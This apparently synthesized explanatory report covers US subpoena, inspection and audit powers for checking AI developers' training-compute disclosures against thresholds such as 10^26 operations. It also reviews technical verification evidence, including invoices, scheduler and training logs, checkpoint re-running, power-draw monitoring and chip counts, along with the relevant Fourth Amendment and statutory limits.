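# Subpoena, Inspection and Audit Powers for Verifying AI Compute Disclosures in the United States

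## What is a compute report, and what limits the government's power to check it?

A compute report tells a government agency how much computing power a developer used to train an AI model, what hardware it used, or where the training ran. Congress has not passed a law requiring AI developers to file these reports. Several state laws and federal bills, however, apply only when training a model took more than a set amount of computing power, and the developer calculates how much it used. An agency that doubts the developer's figure has three main ways to check it: subpoena the records, send inspectors into the data center, or rely on an outside audit that the law requires the developer to pay for. All three raise questions under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, but the limits on each are different.

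### Training compute and the 10^26 threshold

An AI model is essentially a long list of numbers, and training repeatedly adjusts those numbers as a computer works through data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Third Way, a Washington think tank, compares compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus.

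This total differs from speed, which engineers measure in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip for AI work with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, it can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. A single chip would need some 10,000 years to reach 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros, so developers run many thousands of chips side by side. Leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. At peak speed, those chips would have performed between 6 and 7 × 10^25 operations. Real training runs achieve only part of the peak, a share that engineers call utilization.

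President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI brought the figure of 10^26 operations into American policy, telling companies to notify the government about models above it. The order is no longer in force, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, but lawmakers still use the number. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The threshold in California and New York is 10^26 operations, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* adds that the developer must also have had at least $500 million in revenue the year before. The European Union's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also uses 10^26. A revised version of that bill is one of three on frontier AI that *The strongest AI bills yet*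 (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) regarded as serious in early December.

Heim and Koessler give mostly practical reasons for counting the operations used to train a model, even though legislators worry about what the model can do. More training compute tends to go with greater capability, and a developer can cheaply estimate the figure before training starts. Testing for dangerous abilities is difficult and has to wait until there is a model to test. Large amounts of compute are also expensive, so a threshold spares small companies. Heim and Koessler recommend a threshold only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, because some large models are harmless and better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability.

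Some very capable models appear to sit near or below the threshold of 10^26 operations, where a modest error or lie in the count can decide whether the law applies to a model. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, gives a second-hand account of a statement by Anthropic that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 operations, and many used considerably less. CSIS found only three models above the threshold in public estimates as of May 2026. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) had forecast in April 2025 that there would be between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. The trend may have slowed, or outsiders may be missing training runs that developers no longer describe.

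Honest developers can also arrive at different totals, depending on whether they count training done after the main run, which is called pre-training. Developers usually train the model further on narrower tasks, by fine-tuning or by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards. Heim and Koessler wanted to leave this later training out of the count, partly because in 2024 it usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and 14 percent in the largest typical case they knew of. California's threshold includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. The FRONTIER Act's threshold also includes them.

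### What goes into a report, and how it can be wrong

The most detailed federal design for a compute report is a rule proposed in September 2024 by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls within the Commerce Department (Federal Register, 2024). It would have required quarterly notices from any company that was carrying out, or planned within six months, a training run of more than 10^26 operations. Companies would also have had to report any computing cluster, a group of fast-linked machines, with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. Running at its maximum, such a cluster would pass 10^26 operations in under twelve days. The executive order behind the rule called for each cluster's location and total computing power. BIS expected at most 15 companies to have anything to report.

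After a notice, BIS would have sent questions about the training, the security of the finished model and the results of safety tests, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The rule counted multiplying two numbers and adding a third as two operations, a choice that can change a total by a factor of two. BIS could send an incomplete answer back for correction within 14 days, and it could ask for clarification within seven. But the proposed section had no routine for checking whether an answer was true, so a complete but false answer would have passed through the same procedure.

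Compute reporting can fail in three ways. The developer may understate the total, split one training effort into several that each fall below the threshold (for instance, by treating months of reinforcement learning as a separate project), or never file. A developer can also split the work physically across sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that advances in distributed training allow many data centers to work together, so no single site has to look large enough to matter. Failure to file is even harder to detect, because the agency has no figure to check and must first learn that the run took place.

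Northfield AI, an imaginary developer, reports that it trained its newest model with 8 × 10^25 operations, a fifth below the threshold. Its cloud invoices show that it rented 50,000 chips for 100 days over the same period, or 120 million chip-hours. If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, the rented chips could have performed at most about 4.3 × 10^26 operations, more than five times the reported figure. Northfield's report could still be true, because its chips never ran at peak speed and it may have spent many of those hours on experiments or on serving customers. But an agency that saw both numbers would want to know how the chips were used, and would need more than Northfield's word for it.

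### Who holds the evidence, and the three tools

Northfield has the best evidence: the logs of the training run, the budgets and plans, and the engineers who were there. It also has the most to gain from a low figure. The cloud provider's invoices and usage records are a valuable cross-check because they were made for billing, not for a regulator. Heim and Koessler list this kind of check among the advantages of compute as a measure, since a provider can confirm how much a customer used without disclosing proprietary details. The data-center operator, which may also be the cloud provider, controls the building and knows what equipment is in it. A chip seller knows how many chips it shipped and to whom. The electricity supplier has meter readings, though these are better evidence of an operation's size than of its purpose. Scher and Thiergart, who were considering governments trying to deceive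 each other, thought it would be difficult to tell one kind of AI work from another by power consumption.

Most of these companies have no duties under the laws that use the threshold. The California and New York acts bind only model developers, according to CSIS. An earlier California bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have extended obligations to operators of computing clusters. An agency that wants the independent evidence therefore needs some power over businesses that had no obligation to file a report.

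An administrative subpoena is an agency's written order to hand over records or testify. The agency can issue it without going to a judge, but if the recipient refuses, the agency has to ask a court to enforce it.

In an on-site inspection, officials enter the data center, count the chips and compare the machines and records they find with what the developer declared. An inspection is most useful for checking physical facts that documents cannot establish, such as whether the building contains 50,000 chips.

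In a compelled third-party audit, the law requires the developer to hire an independent private firm, which examines the developer's records and writes up its findings. The government receives those findings and may never see the underlying logs.

Congress has sometimes granted several such powers together. BIS based its proposed rule on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which mentions reports, subpoenas and the inspection of premises in one sentence, quoted in the Federal Register notice.

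### The Fourth Amendment in outline

The Fourth Amendment, reproduced in full in Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases*, protects people in their "persons, houses, papers, and effects, against unreasonable searches and seizures". A warrant requires "probable cause", supported by oath, and must specifically describe the place to be searched and the things to be seized. Broadly, a search takes place when officials enter or handle protected property to learn something, or when they intrude on a privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Walking into Northfield's locked server hall is therefore a search, while looking at the building from a public road is not.

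A warrant is a judge's permission to search, given in advance. According to teaching slides from the LSU Law Center, police in an ordinary criminal case must show probable cause based on reliable information and specify the premises and what they are looking for, and an independent magistrate must approve. The procedure exists so that someone with no stake in the investigation decides whether the reasons are good enough and how far the officers may go.

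For a long time it was unclear how far the Fourth Amendment limited inspections by regulators, even in homes. In 1959, in *Frank v. Maryland*, a narrow majority of the Supreme Court regarded a home health inspection as touching only the edge of what the Constitution protects, because the inspector was not looking for evidence of a crime. vLex's *Administrative Search (Update)* recounts Justice William O. Douglas's argument in dissent that much of the government conduct that provoked the amendment had been searches for breaches of shipping regulations, so its protection could hardly be limited to criminal suspects. The Court reversed its position in 1967. FindLaw's *Fourth Amendment Seizures of Property* summarizes the rule since then, which is that officials who want to inspect a building for code violations need a warrant if the occupant objects.

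The key 1967 decision for businesses is the U.S. Supreme Court's *See v. Seattle*. It requires officials to go through a warrant procedure before they can force their way into parts of commercial premises that are closed to the public, or prosecute an owner for keeping them out. In 1978 the Court applied the same principle to federal workplace-safety inspections in *Marshall v. Barlow's*, reasoning that the colonial experience behind the Fourth Amendment involved commercial buildings as well as homes. Lawyers still argue about the history. The Institute for Justice, an advocacy group that opposes warrantless inspections, accepts that "houses" did not include commercial buildings in 1791, but argues from statutes of the period that the framers expected warrants for any place. The LSU slides describe the warrant requirement as a fairly narrow exception to a general right to search. The Court's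 modern rule is closer to the Institute's view, though the Court acknowledged in *See* that officials may reasonably inspect businesses in many more situations than homes.

An administrative search checks compliance with a regulatory scheme rather than looking for evidence of ordinary crime. If the police suspected Northfield's finance chief of embezzlement and wanted the company's servers, they would need a criminal warrant based on evidence of that offense. An agency checking compute reports could seek an administrative warrant, which a judge grants on a lower showing, for example that the site is due for inspection under a neutral schedule. In closely regulated industries, which are under unusually heavy regulation, courts allow inspections without a warrant if certain safeguards are in place. Checks of compute reports are hard to classify as purely administrative, because knowingly giving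 a federal agency a false figure is a crime, and a routine inspection may lead to a prosecution.

The same amendment applies to subpoenas, but less strictly. No official enters the building and the recipient collects the documents itself, so the Court in *See* could call a subpoena a "constructive" search. The usual protection is precompliance review, a chance to have a neutral decision-maker rule on the demand before the recipient can be punished for refusing it. The Court required that chance in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), a case about police demands to see hotel guest registers. How the amendment applies to audits is less settled. It restrains the government and not private firms, but an auditor that the developer hires only because a statute requires it does not fit easily into either category.

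Each of these protections slows the agency down, and most of them give the company warning. A court dispute over a subpoena could last longer than Northfield's 100-day training run. With a few days' notice of an inspection, a dishonest developer could delete logs, relabel jobs or shift work to another site. An agency that could arrive unannounced at any time would catch more of this, but it could also punish a company that had criticized it, or look through trade secrets that have no bearing on the operation count, without first having to justify the visit to a judge. The law has to balance the agency's need for speed and surprise against the need for an outside check on its discretion.

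## What evidence would show that a compute report is false?

An agency that obtains Northfield's records still has to turn them into a number that it can compare with the report. The standard calculation multiplies four quantities:

training compute = chips × peak operations per second × utilization × seconds

Suppose Northfield files a fuller report for its next model. It declares 25,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% utilization for 90 days. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total comes to 7.8 × 10^25 operations, roughly a fifth below the 10^26 threshold. The company's cloud invoices, however, show 40,000 chips over the same 90 days. If all of them trained the model at 40% utilization, the total was 1.24 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold.

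That assumption may be wrong. At full utilization, 40,000 chips could perform 3.1 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, so the run would have stayed under 10^26 if utilization was below about 32%. At 25%, Northfield's reported total would be correct even though its chip count was wrong. Or perhaps utilization really was 40% and the other 15,000 chips were used for something else. The invoices are consistent with all of these explanations, because a customer pays for a reserved chip whether or not it is busy. To tell which explanation is right, the agency needs logs of what the chips did.

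Utilization is the least certain number in the formula. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts it anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, hardware and engineering, and notes that training runs commonly reach about 50%. A claim of 32% would therefore be a little low but plausible.

A chip's peak speed also depends on the format in which it stores numbers. The A100's 312 trillion operations per second applies to 16-bit formats. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) also gives peaks of 19.5 trillion for one 32-bit format and 624 trillion for 8-bit integers. A report that gives a peak speed without the format could be wrong by a factor of two or much more.

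People can also disagree honestly about what to count. During training, chips often repeat a calculation instead of storing its result, which saves memory. Engineers therefore distinguish the unique operations a model requires from the larger number the hardware performs, and each count has its own utilization figure. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a developer that declares 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. If Northfield's chips repeated work at that rate, its 7.8 × 10^25 unique operations would be about 1.2 × 10^26 hardware operations. Both counts would be accurate, so an agency has to specify which one it wants before it can accuse anyone of reporting the wrong one.

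### Invoices and scheduler logs

An invoice is good evidence of how many chips Northfield paid for and for how long. The industry bills by the chip-hour, which is one chip used for one hour. Baker and colleagues call this a coarse but practical measure, because it is familiar and can be physically checked in many ways. Northfield's report comes to 54 million chip-hours and its invoices to 86.4 million, which leaves 32.4 million to explain.

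Invoices overstate training compute when some of the chips sit idle or do other work, and understate it when the company also rents from a second provider, uses an affiliate's account or owns some of its chips. A contract for reserved capacity can help because it may identify the site, the type of chip and the term.

A financial audit can also check whether the company's cash flows are consistent. Baker and colleagues treat this as a supplement because a company can forge documents, though forgery is riskier where employees can safely report it. They also suggest asking whether the declared activity makes sense for the business. For example, a major AI company's claim to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations would warrant further investigation.

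Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate several of these checks for the related purpose of catching smuggled or misused chips. They give a low rating to tracing chips through sales and shipping papers. They give a medium rating to auditing the capacity that cloud providers supply to each customer, but class it as novel because export enforcement does not yet use it.

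The next record to check is the log of the job scheduler, the program that assigns a cluster's chips to tasks. The log typically lists each job's start and end times, the chips it used and the account that submitted it. If 15,000 of Northfield's chips were serving customers, the log should contain those jobs. But engineers choose the job names and can give a training job a misleading one. A developer that rents whole machines may also run its own scheduler, in which case the cloud provider has no independent copy of the log.

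### Training logs, checkpoints and re-running

Training adjusts the model's numbers, called parameters, in steps, using one batch of data per step. A training log typically records each step, how long it took and how well the model was doing. The software also periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters at that moment.

An auditor who knows the model's design and the size of each batch can calculate the operations in one step and multiply by the number of steps. This estimate does not depend on utilization, so the auditor can use it to work out what utilization was. If Northfield's logs show 7.8 × 10^25 operations on 25,000 chips, they support the 40% utilization figure, and the dispute is then about the other 15,000 chips. If they show 1.24 × 10^26, the report is false.

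Northfield writes these logs itself, so it could leave out the last month of training or invent the whole file. Checkpoints are harder to fake because each one has to follow from the one before. Partial re-running relies on this. The developer hands over its code, data, settings and checkpoints. The checker picks a random stretch of training, starts from the checkpoint at its beginning, repeats the steps on other chips and compares the result with the developer's checkpoint from the end of that stretch.

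The checker needs to rerun only a small part of the training. If a developer fabricated 5% of the segments, 60 random draws would hit at least one of them about 95% of the time. *SciCheck* (2026) adds a way to stop the developer from preparing only the segments that the checker will pick. The developer publishes a short digital fingerprint of its checkpoints during training. The checker then picks segments at random, using a source of randomness that did not exist when the developer published the fingerprint. An honest segment reproduces apart from small rounding differences between machines, but a segment that the developer never computed does not.

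The main drawback is that someone has to plan to keep these records before the run starts. An agency that becomes suspicious a year later may find that Northfield kept only the final model. Keeping the records also adds overhead. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, tested a system that signs a record of every training step and occasionally replays one. On a model with 2 billion parameters, training took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory.

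A developer could still forge evidence by joining pieces of different runs or by submitting "training" code that copies in parameters computed earlier. Baker and colleagues describe defenses, such as requiring a random order for the training data and checking that each checkpoint has partly memorized the most recent training data. They acknowledge that researchers have done only limited experiments on these defenses and that someone may find a new attack.

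Re-running also cannot show the agency whether Northfield did other, undeclared computation, because it can confirm only that the 7.8 × 10^25 operations Northfield declared took place.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

Compute accounting is meant to fill that gap. The checker adds up all the chip-hours that the company had, subtracts the ones it can tie to verified work and asks whether enough remain to hide a violation. Baker and colleagues set out three versions. The simplest needs only the active chip-hours and this calculation:

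chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilization)

At 40% utilization, the run Northfield declared accounts for 54 million of its 86.4 million chip-hours, leaving 32.4 million. Crossing the threshold would have taken another 2.2 × 10^25 operations, or about 15.4 million chip-hours at the same utilization. If Northfield can prove that at least 17 million of the remaining hours went to other work, too few are left for the run to have crossed the threshold, so it does not have to account for the rest.

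Baker and colleagues want the checker to assume a high utilization, because a developer that was more efficient than the checker expected could use the difference to hide work. But a high assumption is hard on honest companies with mediocre engineers. At an assumed 50%, Northfield's declared run accounts for only 43.2 million chip-hours, half the total, and the company would have to find another explanation for hours it had wasted. Baker and colleagues propose basing the assumption on what good engineers achieve in practice and helping inefficient companies reach it.

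The second version estimates hardware operations from physical measurements such as power draw. It then limits how many hardware operations a developer may claim for each operation the model required. The third compares the physical pattern of the chips' activity with the pattern the declared work should produce.

All three can be padded. Northfield could most easily lie about its other jobs, because it would not have to attribute the hours it assigns to experiments or customers to the model. It could claim to have run an experiment five times when it ran it once, or submit code full of useless calculations that its chips never performed. Checkers can look for near-duplicate jobs fairly easily, but Baker and colleagues think the useless calculations would be harder to catch.

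### What inspectors could see on site

Inspectors with a legal right to enter could start by counting the equipment. In the procedure Avellar and Grunewald describe, the company first sends an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, and shipping and receiving logs. On site, the inspectors check a random sample of serial numbers against the inventory, photograph the equipment and write up any discrepancies. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as established and highly effective for finding out where chips are, though it is intrusive and expensive.

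A serial-number sticker can be put on a different machine, however, so a matching number doesn't prove that the reported chip is there. In a 2026 indictment that Avellar and Grunewald recount, prosecutors accused three men connected with Super Micro, a server maker, of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used dummy servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for machines that were already gone. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the credentials of everyone present, looking for tampered stickers and confirming that the machines work. A stronger test is to power on each chip and verify its identity using its built-in cryptographic key.

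Even an accurate count shows only what is in the building that day. If inspectors arrive at Northfield's provider six months after training ends, they may find 40,000 chips that now belong to other customers. The count would support the invoices, since the building could have housed the declared fleet and 15,000 more chips. It would not show who used those chips or for what.

The cabling is more informative, because thousands of chips training one model together have to exchange large amounts of data at every step. Serving a finished model to customers takes much smaller groups, from dozens to a few hundred chips, with little traffic between groups. Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference to rule out large training runs, for example by limiting chips to pods of 128 with only low-bandwidth links to the outside. If Northfield's extra 15,000 chips were in pods like these, its claim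 that they serve customers would be more credible. Fast links throughout the building would show only that the chips could have trained together. The test may also become less reliable as engineers learn to train over slower connections, and somebody could have changed the cables before the visit.

A device that records network traffic would add evidence about how compute is used. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes one that captures all traffic entering and leaving a data center, so that a checker can later replay customers' requests and see whether the answers match. The paper leaves the replaying and the search for hidden communication equipment to others.

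### Power draw

Electricity records are attractive as evidence because the meter can belong to someone other than the developer. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that 10,000 Nvidia H100s, which are about as fast as Northfield's imaginary chips, draw around 10 megawatts. By that ratio, Northfield's declared fleet would need about 25 megawatts and the invoiced one about 40. An electricity bill might show which fleet size is closer to the truth if Northfield had the building to itself and kept its chips busy. It would be much less helpful in a building with many tenants.

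Estimating operations from electricity use is harder, because the energy used per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's settings, all of which the operator controls. From experiments on A100s, Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden work power measurements could fail to rule out, as a share of the machine's peak capacity in the declared format. In the worst case it was 116%, which is possible because hidden work may use a faster format. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use could hide at least 41%. The worst-case figure fell to 5.9% when the verifier could re-run the declared work and impose several other restrictions.

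If those ratios held for Northfield's 40,000 chips, which is a large assumption, the company could hide 1.3 × 10^26 operations from the meter alone, more than the whole threshold. Under the tightest version, it could hide 1.8 × 10^25, slightly less than it needed to cross the threshold. Power readings could therefore be decisive in a case like this, but only together with re-running and close control over how the company operates its chips.

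Researchers have had more success using power draw to tell what kind of work chips are doing. Chips that train together alternate about once a second between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows this rhythm as it drifts. It caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise tested hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, a developer using the disguise also needed roughly two to four times as much compute to get an equally good model. All of the power data came from a simulation, so nobody yet knows how well the detector would work in a real data center full of other equipment.

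In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power cable of a single chip and recorded the current while the chip ran permitted work. Software then raised an alarm whenever the current looked different from those recordings. It caught all 188 periods of training hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

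The weak point was the reference recording. When Kimpson mixed 18 short samples of training into the 340 samples that set the alarm level, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. An agency would have to watch closely while a company recorded its reference. It would also need the sensors in place from the start, because an ordinary electricity bill does not record second-by-second changes.

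### Clusters that nobody declared

All of this requires the agency to know where to look, and finding a building that houses an undeclared cluster is harder than visiting it. Baker and colleagues include inspections for undeclared clusters among their supplementary methods. Inspectors would visit a building after satellite images, public records or a tip identified it as suspicious.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably pick out facilities above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, mostly because of their cooling equipment. In the test they cite, a classifier found every facility above that size and missed all four below it. The cooling units on a 1,000-chip facility resemble those on a hospital or hotel, and a 100-chip facility fits inside a 12-meter container. Northfield's 40,000 chips would be hard to miss in one place, but would probably escape notice from above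 if they were divided among forty buildings.

Sales records provide broader evidence. The research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They think more work would trace many of the others and leave perhaps a million unaccounted for. A million chips is 25 times as many as Northfield rented.

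Workers may be the best source of evidence that a compute report is false. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors listed in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 and 529 in Meta's on Llama 3, and those lists probably omit the staff who built and maintained the data centers. Any of these people might notice that a report does not match what they worked on. Whistleblower programs and interviews also need no new technology. But a company can limit knowledge of the true figures to a small, loyal group, and it may need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

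### Reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and several sites

The formula at the start treats training as one continuous run in one place. For a real model, the agency would have to apply it to each stage and site separately and add the results.

Counting later training can change whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose Northfield's extra 15,000 chips spent the 90 days on reinforcement learning for the same model, at 20% utilization. They would have added 2.3 × 10^25 operations and brought the total to 1.01 × 10^26. The model would then just cross the threshold under California's law and the FRONTIER Act, which count later training. Northfield's report of 7.8 × 10^25 would be false as a total because, although accurate for pre-training, it omits the reinforcement learning.

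Reinforcement learning is also harder to recognize. In many forms, the model generates its own training data, which looks much like answering customers on the chips. A scheduler log might list this work as serving, and it can run in small pods with low-bandwidth links. An agency would have to decide whether the compute used to generate the data counts toward the total. Re-running the training to check a report is harder too, because one of the main defenses against forgery requires the training data to be in random order. Baker and colleagues point out that this is impossible when the model produces the data as it learns.

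Fine-tuning raises a smaller version of the same problem. One job may use little compute, but a company can run hundreds. Power signatures may not distinguish these jobs well from pre-training, because the two have overlapping rhythms. In a simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, fine-tuning had a rhythm of 0.3 to 0.7 cycles per second and large training runs had one of 0.5 to 1.5. Some proposals for international agreements set a separate limit for fine-tuning. One listed by Koopmanschap and Barten would prohibit training above 10^24 operations and post-training above 10^23.

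Splitting a training run across several sites weakens most of the physical evidence, and each cloud provider's invoice may be accurate but unremarkable. It weakens the training record less, because the sites together produce one model, whose checkpoints should form one continuous history. An agency that suspects a split run would do better to start with the finished model and trace that history backward than to start with any one building.

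### What an agency could use today

Most of the methods that are ready now are old-fashioned. Scher and Thiergart thought that governments could have chip counts and detailed registers of chip use working within a year. They gave compute accounting a similar timetable but rated it less feasible, and they expected partial re-running to be ready in one to five years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found a similar divide in April 2026. Regulatory reporting was already possible, but meters built into chips and formal proofs of training were still in research and development.

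The most ambitious idea would build the check into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor to monitor it. These processors could combine their records and certify that a model took fewer than a given number of operations, without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model. Trying to open the case would erase the keys used to sign these statements. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version would work, but engineers must still solve several problems before anyone could rely on it.

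An American agency may not need to wait for this research, most of which assumes that a government is cheating with the help of the chip designer, the cloud provider and the developer. An agency checking Northfield could usually trust the cloud provider's logs and the performance counters already built into the chips. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who trusts those counters does not need power sensors to work out how much computing took place. Checking is harder with a company like Google, which develops models and runs its own cloud, because the agency would then be relying on the records of the company it is investigating.

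| Evidence | Who has it | Tool that reaches it | Ready to use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices and contracts | Cloud provider, developer | Subpoena | Yes |
| Job-scheduler logs | Developer, sometimes the data-center operator | Subpoena or audit | Yes, if someone kept them |
| Training logs and checkpoints | Developer | Audit, or subpoena | Yes for reading them |
| Re-running part of the training | Developer, which must supply code, data and checkpoints | Audit | Research; Liu and Sharma tested up to 2 billion parameters |
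| Chip counts and serial numbers | Data-center operator; chip sellers have sales records | Inspection; subpoena for sales records | Yes |
| Network layout | Data-center operator | Inspection | Yes, but shows what was possible, not what happened |
| Power draw | Electricity supplier, data-center operator | Subpoena for past bills; inspection to check or install sensors | Yes for the size of the load; research for the type of work |
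| What employees know | Staff of the developer and its suppliers | Subpoena for testimony; interviews during an audit or inspection | Yes |

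## Which agencies can demand or inspect compute records now, and what would the bills of 2026 add?

Congress has not given any federal agency a power designed for checking compute reports. An agency that doubted Northfield's figure would have to use a power written for another field. It could not create its own by regulation, because the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies operate, allows them to demand reports or inspect businesses only where another law authorizes it. The closest fits are the Defense Production Act, the export-control laws and the Federal Trade Commission Act. Congress wrote all three for purposes that differ greatly from checking a compute report, and only the Defense Production Act expressly covers a company's premises.

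The bills of late 2026 would bring more outsiders into AI companies, mostly to test models. Public accounts of the bills describe no new power to subpoena a cloud provider or enter a data center.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 so that the President could direct industry toward national defense. Section 705 of the Act lets the President obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The President may require reports, take sworn testimony, and inspect books, records, premises and property.

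Two features make this power unusually well suited to checking compute. It applies to "any person", so the President could use it on Northfield's cloud provider, chip seller or electricity supplier, none of which has any duty under the laws that use the 10^26 threshold. It also lets the President require people to keep records, so an order made before training began could oblige Northfield to save the logs and checkpoints that an auditor would later need.

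Presidents usually delegate the power. Notes in the U.S. Code record a 1974 delegation to the Secretary of Energy and several from 2020, including one to the Secretary of Health and Human Services over the hoarding of medical supplies. A President who wanted compute records could delegate the power to Commerce, Energy or another department without waiting for Congress to create a new office.

The inquiry must be necessary or appropriate for enforcing or administering the Act, though the text leaves that judgment to the President. In 2003 Congress added that the power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. That language would fairly easily cover a study of who can train the largest models and on what hardware, but it would be much harder to apply to an inquiry into whether Northfield owed California a safety report.

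The President must also first issue regulations guaranteeing that a competent authority has defined the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and that no adequate and authoritative data are available from a federal or other responsible agency. BIS already has such regulations for its surveys of defense industries. Northfield might argue that the second condition blocks any further demand, because the government already has its compute report. The agency would probably reply that a figure at odds with the company's own invoices is not authoritative.

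If Northfield ignored a subpoena, the government could ask a federal district court to order it to comply, and the court could punish further refusal as contempt. That power covers only testimony and documents. For a refused inspection, the government would probably have to use the Act's next section, which lets a court order compliance with any of the Act's provisions. Willful refusal is also a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison. Section 705 contains no rules about warrants, notice or the hours of a visit.

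The company has some protections. A witness under subpoena may bring a lawyer and make a record of the testimony. If Northfield supplies a copy of a record and swears that it is accurate, officials cannot make it move the original. A sworn copy is enough for most invoices, but for a training log that someone may have edited, an agency would want the original file and the machine that holds it, and would have to examine them where Northfield keeps them. If Northfield asks for confidential treatment, the government may not publish the information unless the President finds that secrecy would harm the national defense. An official who willfully breaks that rule can go to prison.

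The power's main weakness is that it is temporary. Congress renews most of the Act, including section 705, for a few years at a time. The 2018 renewal ran to September 30, 2025, so an agency using section 705 now must rely on either a later extension or the section's own wording, which gives the President the power while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". On that wording, even if the Act had lapsed in September 2025, the power would last until September 2027. A company could argue that the Act's termination clause ends all of section 705, including the two-year provision. The government's position is stronger for conduct before the end date, because the Act preserves lawsuits and prosecutions over earlier violations.

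The U.S. Code's *Data collection authority of President*, in the title on the armed forces, is a near-copy of section 705 that would avoid the problem of renewal. Like section 705, it allows subpoenas, record-keeping orders and the inspection of premises. But the President can use it only to administer certain chapters on the defense industry, so it would help mainly if Northfield's computing mattered to a program under those chapters.

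### The 2023 order and the rule that never took effect

In January 2024, before there was a permanent rule, the Biden White House announced that Commerce had invoked the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful AI systems report information, including safety-test results. That September, BIS proposed quarterly reports, which would have made this reporting regular.

BIS's proposed rule never became binding because the agency had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the underlying executive order on January 20, 2025.

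The proposal had no routine for checking answers, but BIS could have used section 705 to check them. If Northfield had filed its figure of 7.8 × 10^25 operations under a final rule, BIS could have subpoenaed the cloud provider's invoices, questioned the engineers under oath and asked to see the servers, all to administer a rule made under the Act. Without the rule, BIS would have to make the same demands as part of an industry study. As long as the Act is in force, a new President could restore the reporting duty by order, without a vote in Congress, and the next President could remove it the same way.

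### Export-control investigations

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives Commerce stronger powers for a narrower purpose. Under its enforcement section, 50 U.S.C. 4820, officials can require and inspect the records of anyone subject to the Act. They can subpoena documents and testimony, and can inspect, search or seize controlled goods. Commerce can also visit a buyer before granting an export license, or check after shipment that the goods went where the exporter said they would. Its agents can execute warrants and make arrests. The export regulations require companies to keep transaction records for five years, so the records are more likely to exist when an investigator asks for them.

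BIS can use all these powers only to enforce export controls. Suppose it suspected that Northfield's provider had smuggled some of its chips to China and was still billing for the missing machines. BIS could demand the provider's invoices and try to count the chips, and would learn how many Northfield had actually used. It could not open the same investigation just because Northfield's training total looked low.

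In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled exports of the parameters of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Export investigators would then have determined whether a model had crossed that threshold. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

Commerce has since shown that it will stretch export law to deal with an American AI company. In 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic's model Fable because of a vulnerability. LawAI, a research institute on AI and law, criticized the government for relying on improvised and possibly unlawful authority that Congress had not designed for AI, and for giving the company no due process. The institute took no firm view on whether the decision was wise. Northfield's lawyers could make the same complaint if Commerce used an export investigation to check a compute report.

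### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces laws against unfair competition and unfair or deceptive business practices. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can order companies to file special reports or answer written questions under oath, even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. The questions can concern almost any part of a company's business or management.

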